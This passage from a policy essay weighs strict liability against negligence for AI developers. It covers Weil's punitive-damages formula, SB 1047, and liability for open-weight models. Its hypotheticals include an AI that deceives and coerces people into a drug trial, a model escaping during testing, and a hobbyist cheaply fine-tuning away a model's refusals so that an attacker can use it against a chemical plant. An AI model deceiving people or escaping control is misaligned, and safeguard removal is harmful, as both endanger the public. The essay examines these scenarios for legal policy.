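Weil does not always apply the formula this way. In the same post, he suggests measuring CT by the harm the system has actually done. That would cut the award to $1 billion, and the developer would expect to pay only $10 million for a $1 billion risk. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil 2024) has a similar problem. Weil imagines an AI system that tricks and coerces 100 people into a drug trial, where each suffers $100,000 of harm. The system also carried a 0.2% risk of a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected loss of $2 billion,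 so he awards each victim $20 million in punitive damages. That amount is right only if the harmful trial was certain to happen. If it had a 10% chance of happening, the total award should be $20 billion.

### Could courts make it work?

The correct version of the formula brings back the problem of insolvency. A developer worth $50 billion can't pay $100 billion in punitive damages plus $1 billion in compensation, so it expects to pay about half of what it should. The punitive award also grows as the smaller accident becomes less likely. It would be $10 billion, which the developer could afford, if the accident had a 10% chance of happening, but $1 trillion if the chance were 0.1%.

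Weil's plan therefore depends on smaller accidents being fairly common and happening before a catastrophe. He accepts that it would work poorly if developers expected few such accidents. He also recognizes that a company might learn to prevent them without making a catastrophe any less likely.

Estimating the risk of catastrophe is at least as difficult. If the plaintiffs' expert puts it at 1 in 1,000 and the developer's expert puts it at 1 in a million, the punitive damages could be $1 trillion under the first estimate or $1 billion under the second. Weil replies that regulators have to estimate the same risks, and that a jury will know more because it has seen how the system failed. But his formula uses the risk that a reasonable person would have estimated before the release, so the jury would have to set much of that knowledge aside. A regulator can also order a test without estimating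 the danger exactly, while a jury has to decide on a specific dollar amount.

Large punitive awards also face legal obstacles. Weil says state courts or legislatures could drop the requirement of malice or recklessness, but they can't override the federal Constitution. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), it barred juries from using punitive damages to punish a defendant for harming people outside the lawsuit. An award of 100 times the compensation, for a catastrophe that never happened, would be very hard to defend.

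Weil would also require developers to buy liability insurance, with more coverage for more dangerous models. A developer that couldn't find an affordable policy or raise enough capital to insure itself could not release its model. This would put a price on the risk before anyone was hurt and give the insurer, a cautious outsider, a say in whether the model was released.

Insurers may not be able to do this job. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung note in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024) that insurers usually cap payouts and might find unprecedented catastrophes impossible to insure. California courts also don't let defendants pass punitive damages on to their insurers, so a policy there would not cover the largest part of the damages Weil proposes unless that rule changed.

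Another proposal, described on Oxford Law Blogs (2025), would make AI firms share liability for each other's catastrophic failures. Each firm would then have a reason to give its rivals useful safety tools. But even ten developers worth $500 billion each could together pay only half of a $10 trillion loss.

SB 1047 contained none of Weil's main proposals, which were strict liability, punitive damages based on the risk of catastrophe, and compulsory insurance. In May 2024 he praised an early version for the precautions it listed and for allowing punitive damages, but he complained that it held developers liable only if they failed to take those precautions. He also objected that the bill tied civil penalties to the cost of training the model. Two models that cost the same to train would have carried the same maximum penalty, even if one was a hundred times more likely to cause a catastrophe.

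### Tort law or regulation?

Van der Merwe and colleagues saw tort law as a supplement to regulation. If forced to choose, they would probably pick regulation, but they thought lawsuits could fill the gap until legislators acted and could later push companies to do more than the rules required. They doubted that tort law could be the main safeguard, because cases take years and usually settle, and harms such as election interference may not injure anyone in a way that a court can compensate. Liability also has the least effect on developers that underestimate their own risks, who may be the most eager to release their models.

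Weil replied that tort law should come first. He argued that a legislature could announce strict liability before any case reached court, and that compulsory insurance would restrain overconfident developers. He also thought regulators knew too little about frontier models to write good rules and could only require safety methods that already existed.

Weil's last point is his strongest. Suppose nobody has yet invented the $2 million precaution in the example. A regulator can't require it, and a jury would be unlikely to find the developer careless for not using it. Under strict liability, the developer would save $3 million by inventing it, before research costs. This is a good reason to prefer strict liability for accidents whose damages a company can afford to pay, but for catastrophes Weil's argument still depends on the punitive damages he proposes.

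He admits that tort law would struggle with political disinformation, developers in other countries, and AI projects that a government had taken over.

### Ramakrishnan's defense of negligence

By 2026 Ramakrishnan was defending negligence as the main form of tort liability for AI, while insisting that it was not enough. He points out that it is the only form that clearly applies to AI developers today. It also covers harm from models that nobody has sold, such as a stolen model or one that escapes during testing, as in the Attorney General's allegations against OpenAI, whereas product liability generally requires a sale or other commercial distribution.

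He thinks a general rule of strict liability would go too far. He imagines a model that teaches coding so well that a beginner learns enough to break into a crypto wallet and steal the money. Strict liability for all misuse would make the developer pay for the theft, and he doubts any court would accept that. He also worries that developers would withhold useful medical or technical help.

Ramakrishnan wants courts to adapt negligence law in two ways. First, juries should be able to infer that a developer was careless from a model's flagrant misbehavior alone, such as a chatbot encouraging a teenager to kill himself. This builds on res ipsa loquitur, an old doctrine that lets a jury infer negligence from the kind of accident that happened. Second, the duty of care should extend to some financial and emotional harm when a model does something that would be a crime or an intentional tort if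 a person did it. A customer defrauded by an AI sales agent could then sue the developer for negligence. This would be a real change in California, where businesses near the Aliso Canyon gas leak could not recover lost income because they had suffered no injury or property damage.

These reforms would bring negligence close to strict liability for the worst behavior, and Ramakrishnan is also open to strict product liability in those cases. He disagrees with Weil mostly about misuse and about harm that a careful developer could not have prevented.

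Weil and Ramakrishnan also disagree about causation. According to Ramakrishnan, Weil argues that a victim who proves the developer skipped a safety test must still show that the test would have prevented the injury, which is hard to do with an opaque model. Ramakrishnan answers that courts often relax this requirement when the carelessness is clear. One of his examples is the California case *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), in which a father and son drowned in a motel pool that had no lifeguard. The state supreme court required the motel to prove that its failings had not caused the deaths.

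His most surprising argument is that strict liability can make a developer less careful about catastrophes. He gives the example of a developer worth $5 billion whose model has a 2% chance of causing $200 billion of harm. It can choose among three safety programs:

| Safety program | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Expected harm to the public | Developer's expected loss under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
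| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $50 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $25 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $5 million |

Under strict liability, a purely self-interested developer picks the basic program because its cost and expected loss total $60 million, compared with $75 million for the advanced program and $205 million for the comprehensive one. Under negligence, a better program also improves the developer's chances in court, and Ramakrishnan concludes that this gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt the advanced or comprehensive program.

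Ramakrishnan's numbers only partly support that conclusion. If a developer with the basic program is sure to lose in court, the advanced program is worth buying when it gives the developer more than a 60% chance of winning. The comprehensive program is never worth buying, because it costs $190 million more than the basic one and even certain victory in court would save only $50 million. Ramakrishnan also says that insolvency remains a severe problem under negligence, and that a developer facing a ruinous claim might take even bigger risks in the hope of earning enough to survive.

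### Judging the people who build AI

Bryan Choi, a law professor at the University of Colorado, prefers negligence because it depends on how carefully engineers designed, tested and maintained the system. In *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, Choi (2024) objects that strict liability and product liability focus on the technology instead, which lets engineers distance themselves from the harm they cause.

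Choi also doubts that strict liability would improve safety if developers don't know how to prevent harm at a reasonable cost. It would then only penalize releasing AI, though he accepts that this might suit people who think AI isn't ready for the public. Weil would answer that the penalty gives developers a reason to learn how to prevent harm.

Because experts disagree about good practice, Choi suggests judging AI developers somewhat as courts judge doctors, by the customs of their profession. A developer that followed a respected minority approach would not be negligent, but one that did something obviously unacceptable still could be. This would make the law more predictable, but it would give a few companies a lot of power to set their own standard. If none of them tested for attacks on chemical plants, neighbors who sued after being injured in such an attack would probably lose, whereas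 under ordinary negligence law a jury could find the whole industry careless.

Finding independent witnesses could also be difficult. Ramakrishnan notes that many outside testers used to work for the leading developers and depend on them for model access.

### Would strict liability encourage safety research?

A developer that investigates its model's dangers may produce evidence that future plaintiffs can use against it, which gives it a reason not to investigate. Carmakers and chemical companies face similar incentives, but regulators can require them to test anyway. SB 53, by contrast, leaves much of the content of a safety plan to the developer.

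Van der Merwe and colleagues raised this problem in 2024 and suggested strict liability for some risks as one possible remedy. This makes some sense because a record of what the developer knew is less dangerous to it if plaintiffs don't have to prove carelessness. A developer that must pay for accidents even when it was careful also gains by finding cheap ways to prevent them.

Two years later, Ramakrishnan argued that strict liability would be a partial solution at most. Evidence that a company ignored a danger would still expose it to punitive damages and larger awards for pain and suffering. Evidence of causation would become even more damaging, because the plaintiff would no longer have to prove carelessness. Suppose a developer can either offer a model through its own servers, which keep logs, or let anyone download it. After a cyberattack, victims would struggle to prove that the attacker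 had used the downloaded model. Both strict liability and negligence therefore give the developer a reason to choose the downloadable release, which is riskier, but under negligence the developer also has to worry that a jury will find that choice careless.

Weil's punitive damages could give developers more reason to avoid safety tests. If a test raised the estimated chance of the $10 trillion catastrophe from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, it would also raise the award from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Weil wants to keep developers from benefiting from ignorance by basing the award on what they should have known as well as what they knew, but a jury can't easily tell what a test would have found if nobody ran it.

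Strict liability would encourage research that prevents accidents, but it would give developers little reason to share what they learn and some reason not to keep records. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could impose extra damages on developers that fail to investigate and disclose harm or to hire independent investigators. Directors of a company that hired no independent investigators could be personally liable after a catastrophe. He doubts that this would be enough, and he wants the law to require developers to investigate their models' risks, with independent experts checking their work before anyone is hurt. In September 2024 he had argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that detailed regulation might be premature because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged, but in the last footnote of his 2026 article he writes that they are now emerging.

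## Would liability discourage AI development and open models?

Opponents of SB 1047 gave three reasons for thinking it would slow AI development. Some said liability would raise every developer's costs. Others said the bill's standards were so vague that developers would hold back even safe models. Makers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify, said they would suffer most because they can't control or recall a model after releasing it.

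### Costs and vague standards

Chamber of Progress (2024) told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the bill would "limit competition and slow innovation". After the final amendments, TechNet, the National Venture Capital Association and 11 other groups signed CalChamber's *Request for Veto* (2024). The letter warned that compliance costs and liability for other people's misuse would drive investment out of California and cost the state tens of millions of dollars in tax revenue, but it gave no calculation.

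Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm with stakes in nearly 100 AI companies, argued that the bill would hurt startups most because they would have to hire outside lawyers, while large companies already employ many. Wiener had answered similar complaints by saying that the bill exempted startups, since it covered only models that cost over $100 million to train. The firm replied that several of its startups had raised more than that. But a company that can spend $100 million on computing power for one model can probably afford outside lawyers. Many of the costs in the firm's letter also came from audits and safety protocols, which a developer would not face under ordinary tort law.

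The firm also predicted that developers would leave the state, and noted that Apple and Meta had withheld AI products from the European Union because of its regulations. In *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024), Wiener wrote that moving would not help, because the bill applied to any developer doing business in California. Similarly, in tort, a company that sells to Californians can generally be sued in California for injuries its product causes there, wherever it is based.

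The complaint about vagueness was stronger. Andreessen Horowitz expected the July text's "reasonable assurance" standard to have a "chilling effect" until courts clarified it. According to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*, Meta objected that the bill demanded compliance with "standards that don't exist", since there were no accepted benchmarks for the safety tests it required. A developer that can't tell what the law requires may withhold a safe model if liability would cost it far more than being too careful.

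The August change to "reasonable care" still didn't specify which tests developers should run. CalChamber asked whether releasing a model could ever be reasonable if the developer could not rule out a catastrophe caused by someone else. It could, because reasonable care doesn't require a company to eliminate all risk; carmakers, for example, sell cars knowing that some buyers will drive drunk.

Some developers feared more liability than the bill would have created. Carlos Gaitan, whose company makes AI weather forecasts, said he would be liable if an arsonist used a forecast to start a fire (GovTech's *Some in Industry Push Back Against California’s AI Regulations*). He accepted that the bill did not yet cover his company but worried that it would as his models grew. Even if it did, the bill dealt only with catastrophic harm, and a negligence suit over an accurate forecast would almost certainly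 fail. But a founder who expects to be liable may still hold back a useful product.

### Did software thrive because it was hard to sue?

Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, argues in Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)* that the broader expansion of American tort liability was a failure. He describes how courts began holding manufacturers strictly liable in the mid-20th century, hoping that companies would compete to make safer products. He blames the expansion for driving vaccine makers out of the market, nearly closing daycare centers through insurance costs, and making companies wary of anything new, though he concedes that the evidence on how many lives it saved is mixed.

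Software has mostly escaped tort liability. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* gives three reasons: software rarely causes physical harm directly, nobody has settled what careful programming requires, and users sign contracts that disclaim liability. Ball thinks this "liability wall" helped make software the main driver of American growth, and that tort suits could halt that growth.

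His history doesn't separate the effect of liability from the other changes in those decades. He also lists SpaceX's rocket launches among the innovations that benefited from liability waivers, but injured bystanders still have a source of compensation, because federal law requires launch companies to insure against their claims and the government may pay claims above the insured amount.

Ball doesn't expect AI developers to avoid tort liability for long. He believes tort law probably already applies to AI and that developers should seek a compromise, such as protection from lawsuits for companies that follow industry best practices. His more ambitious idea is for AI systems to negotiate contracts that divide the risk between a developer and its business customers. The contracts could include compensation for bystanders, and in return developers would be shielded from tort claims. A reader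 objected in the comments that an injured bystander never agreed to any contract with the developer.

That objection also applies to Andreessen Horowitz's argument that SB 1047 would expand liability because contracts often prevent software users from suing in negligence over purely financial losses. The chemical plant's neighbors signed no contract, and their losses are physical injuries rather than purely financial ones.

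### When someone else removes the safeguards

Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse to help with cyberattacks and then releases its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. A hobbyist retrains the model for a few hundred dollars to stop refusing and posts the new version online. An attacker downloads that version and uses it to open a valve at a chemical plant. The developer has never dealt with either person, can't see what they are doing, and can't delete their copies.

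Opponents of SB 1047 thought it unfair to hold the developer responsible. Mozilla (2024), writing with the open-source AI groups EleutherAI and Hugging Face, compared this to making the developer of a word processor promise that nobody would use it to write a ransom note. Representative Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, predicted that developers would stop releasing open models (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* explains that many startups rely on open models because they can't afford to train their own. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, called the bill "troubling" and feared that it would concentrate AI in a few big companies, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*.

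The ransom note comparison is weak for the most capable models. A word processor barely helps a kidnapper, whereas a frontier model might let an amateur carry out an attack that used to require an expert.

Under negligence law, a developer could be liable even though it can't control an open model after release, because the release itself may have been careless. People often remove safeguards from open models, so a reasonable developer would test a copy without them. If that copy gave attackers little help they couldn't get elsewhere, the release would probably be reasonable. If it gave them a lot, the developer could remove dangerous material from the training data, release a weaker model, or offer the model only through its own servers, where it could watch for attacks and cut off access. A jury could also weigh the benefits of an open release to researchers and small companies.

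The neighbors would still have to prove causation. The developer would blame the hobbyist and the attacker, but both men's actions were foreseeable. Its better defense would be that an equally capable open model was already available. If the neighbors won, the developer could have to pay all the medical bills and lost wages, since the hobbyist may be anonymous and the attacker has no money.

Under a general rule of strict liability, even a developer that had taken all these precautions would have to pay if its model caused the neighbors' injuries. Existing product liability law is narrower. In California, a manufacturer can escape liability if someone later modified the product in a way too extraordinary to foresee. Removing a model's safeguards is too common for that defense to work. But product liability usually requires a commercial transaction, so a developer that gave its model away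 might not be subject to it.

### The $10 million threshold

Under the June 2024 version of SB 1047, the original developer of a covered model remained responsible when others fine-tuned it, meaning trained it further on new data, unless they used at least 3 × 10^25 calculations. At that point, whoever fine-tuned the model became responsible for the result. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection doubted that any developer could guarantee a model's safety against that much retraining by others. By their figures, GPT-4 was trained on about 13 trillion tokens, or pieces of text, but fine-tuning on about 200,000, one 65-millionth as many, could begin to change a model's behavior.

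In August, legislators added a cost threshold for fine-tuning. Under the final text of SB 1047, someone who fine-tuned a covered model became its new developer only if they used a specified amount of computing power and spent more than $10 million on it. This reassured startups that adapt other companies' models. According to the unsigned *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, someone who spent less "has no obligations under the bill".

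The threshold protected companies that build on open models but gave little protection to companies that release them. The hobbyist in the example spent a few hundred dollars, so he would have had no duties under the bill. The original developer would still have had to take reasonable care to prevent such a modified model from enabling a catastrophe.

The bill's final text was also badly drafted. It counted a fine-tuned copy of a covered model as a "derivative" only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Under a literal reading, a copy that a hobbyist fine-tuned for less was neither a new covered model nor a derivative of the old one, so the developer could have argued that it had no duty concerning that copy. The Attorney General would have replied that the original model still "materially enabled" the harm, and that the bill required developers to test for dangerous modifications.

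Another amendment settled the argument over shutdowns. Wiener had always said developers would not have to be able to shut down models they no longer controlled, but Andreessen Horowitz pointed out that the July text had no such limit. The final text limited the requirement to covered models under the developer's control.

CalChamber still objected that someone could fine-tune a model on data about biological or nuclear weapons, and that the original developer would have to guarantee what such people might do years or decades later. The bill required only reasonable care, and it excluded harm that the developer's own release hadn't caused or materially enabled. But CalChamber was right that developers would have to anticipate what strangers might add to their models. *Coalition Letter on California Bill SB 1047*, published by the R Street Institute, a think tank, predicted "a gradual legislated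 phasing out of open-source AI near today's frontier." That could have happened if models became dangerous enough and developers found no way to make safeguards survive retraining.

### Who should pay when the benefits are free?

Wiener replied that injured people could already sue developers for negligence. That is a good answer to critics who blamed the bill for creating a duty of care, but it is less reassuring to a developer who thinks existing law already discourages useful work.

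Weil's theory suggests a stronger reply. Strict liability makes developers pay only for the harm they cause, so a developer that can't profit under it depends on victims bearing that cost. The argument works best when a developer earns a large share of the value it creates, which open developers usually don't.

Suppose a model would bring the public $50 million in benefits and cause $10 million in expected harm, even with every reasonable precaution. Releasing it would do more good than harm. Under strict liability, a closed developer that charges $20 million for access would make $10 million. An open developer that gives the model away and earns $3 million from technical support would lose $7 million, so it would not release the model. Under negligence, the open developer would owe nothing because it took those precautions, so it would release the model and the victims would bear the $10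 million loss.

The government could solve this problem by subsidizing useful open models, so that the public, which benefits from them, would help pay for the harm they cause. SB 1047 proposed a small step in that direction with CalCompute, a public computing cluster that would have given researchers and startups cheaper computing power. But unless legislators fund a large enough subsidy, strict liability will prevent some worthwhile open releases.

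But the benefits of open models don't justify every release. If the expected harm in the example were $60 million, keeping the model closed or not releasing it would be better. Strict liability would stop the open release, while a negligence rule would stop it only if the developer expected a jury to find the release itself careless. Negligence therefore seems better for open models with modest risks, and the case for strict liability grows as models become more dangerous.

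### Evidence from medical devices

The best evidence that liability can discourage innovation comes from medical implants. In 1990 Vitek, the leading maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt after its products failed. Patients then sued DuPont, a much richer company that had supplied the polymer for the implants. DuPont and other suppliers grew wary of selling to any implant maker, and many withdrew from the market.

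*When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) compared US patents on implants with patents on other medical devices from 1985 to 1995, excluding the jaw and breast implants at the center of the lawsuits. After 1990, implant patents fell by 36% relative to patents on the other devices. Foreign companies, which could more easily buy polymers elsewhere, were much less affected. The suppliers' own polymer patents did not fall. In 1998 Congress protected suppliers from most such lawsuits, and implant patenting gradually recovered four to five years later.

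Like DuPont, an open AI developer supplies a general-purpose product to many small companies, earns little from most of them, and may be the only company involved with enough money to be worth suing. Galasso and Luo suggest that AI startups could face a similar problem. But DuPont could stop selling to implant makers and keep its other customers, whereas a company that posts a model online can't exclude only the risky users.

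But the study covers one unusual shock in one industry. Galasso and Luo put the cost of the lost devices at $4.1 billion or more per year, without subtracting the value of any injuries avoided. They also describe two earlier studies that linked higher liability to more innovation. One found that large US companies with higher liability insurance costs in the 1980s spent more on research, and the other found that medical device patenting fell in states that reduced doctors' liability. Liability can encourage innovation when companies respond by inventing safer products.

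*Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024), a later study, tracks 45 leading device companies from 1995 to 2020. After mass lawsuits began, defendants introduced about 40% fewer new products in the categories under litigation, typically for about seven years, but introductions there recovered soon after the cases ended. Their other products were unaffected, and their patenting did not slow. Devices introduced after the litigation were also associated with fewer and less severe injuries and malfunctions. A temporary slowdown may be worthwhile if companies use the time to fix dangerous products, though seven years would be a very long time in AI.

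None of these studies measures the effect of liability on AI. They show that lawsuits can cut off the supply of a useful material to small companies, but they give no reason to expect a general decline in innovation.

### Open models from abroad

Andreessen Horowitz warned in 2024 that Chinese companies were catching up with American ones. Chinese companies now make the best open models, which are only a few months behind the best closed ones.

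The plant's neighbors might struggle to sue a Chinese developer in California. A court can usually hear a case against a foreign company only if the company deliberately did business in the state and the case relates to that business. Selling Californians access to a model would probably count, but posting model weights online for anyone to download for free might not. Even if the neighbors won, they might be unable to collect damages from a company with no assets in the United States.

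Strict rules could therefore lead startups to replace American open models with Chinese ones without making either kind safer. American developers could also defend themselves in court by arguing that the attacker would have used a Chinese model instead. American companies that modify Chinese models or build products on them would be easier to sue, but plaintiffs would still be unable to sue a hobbyist who posts an altered copy anonymously.
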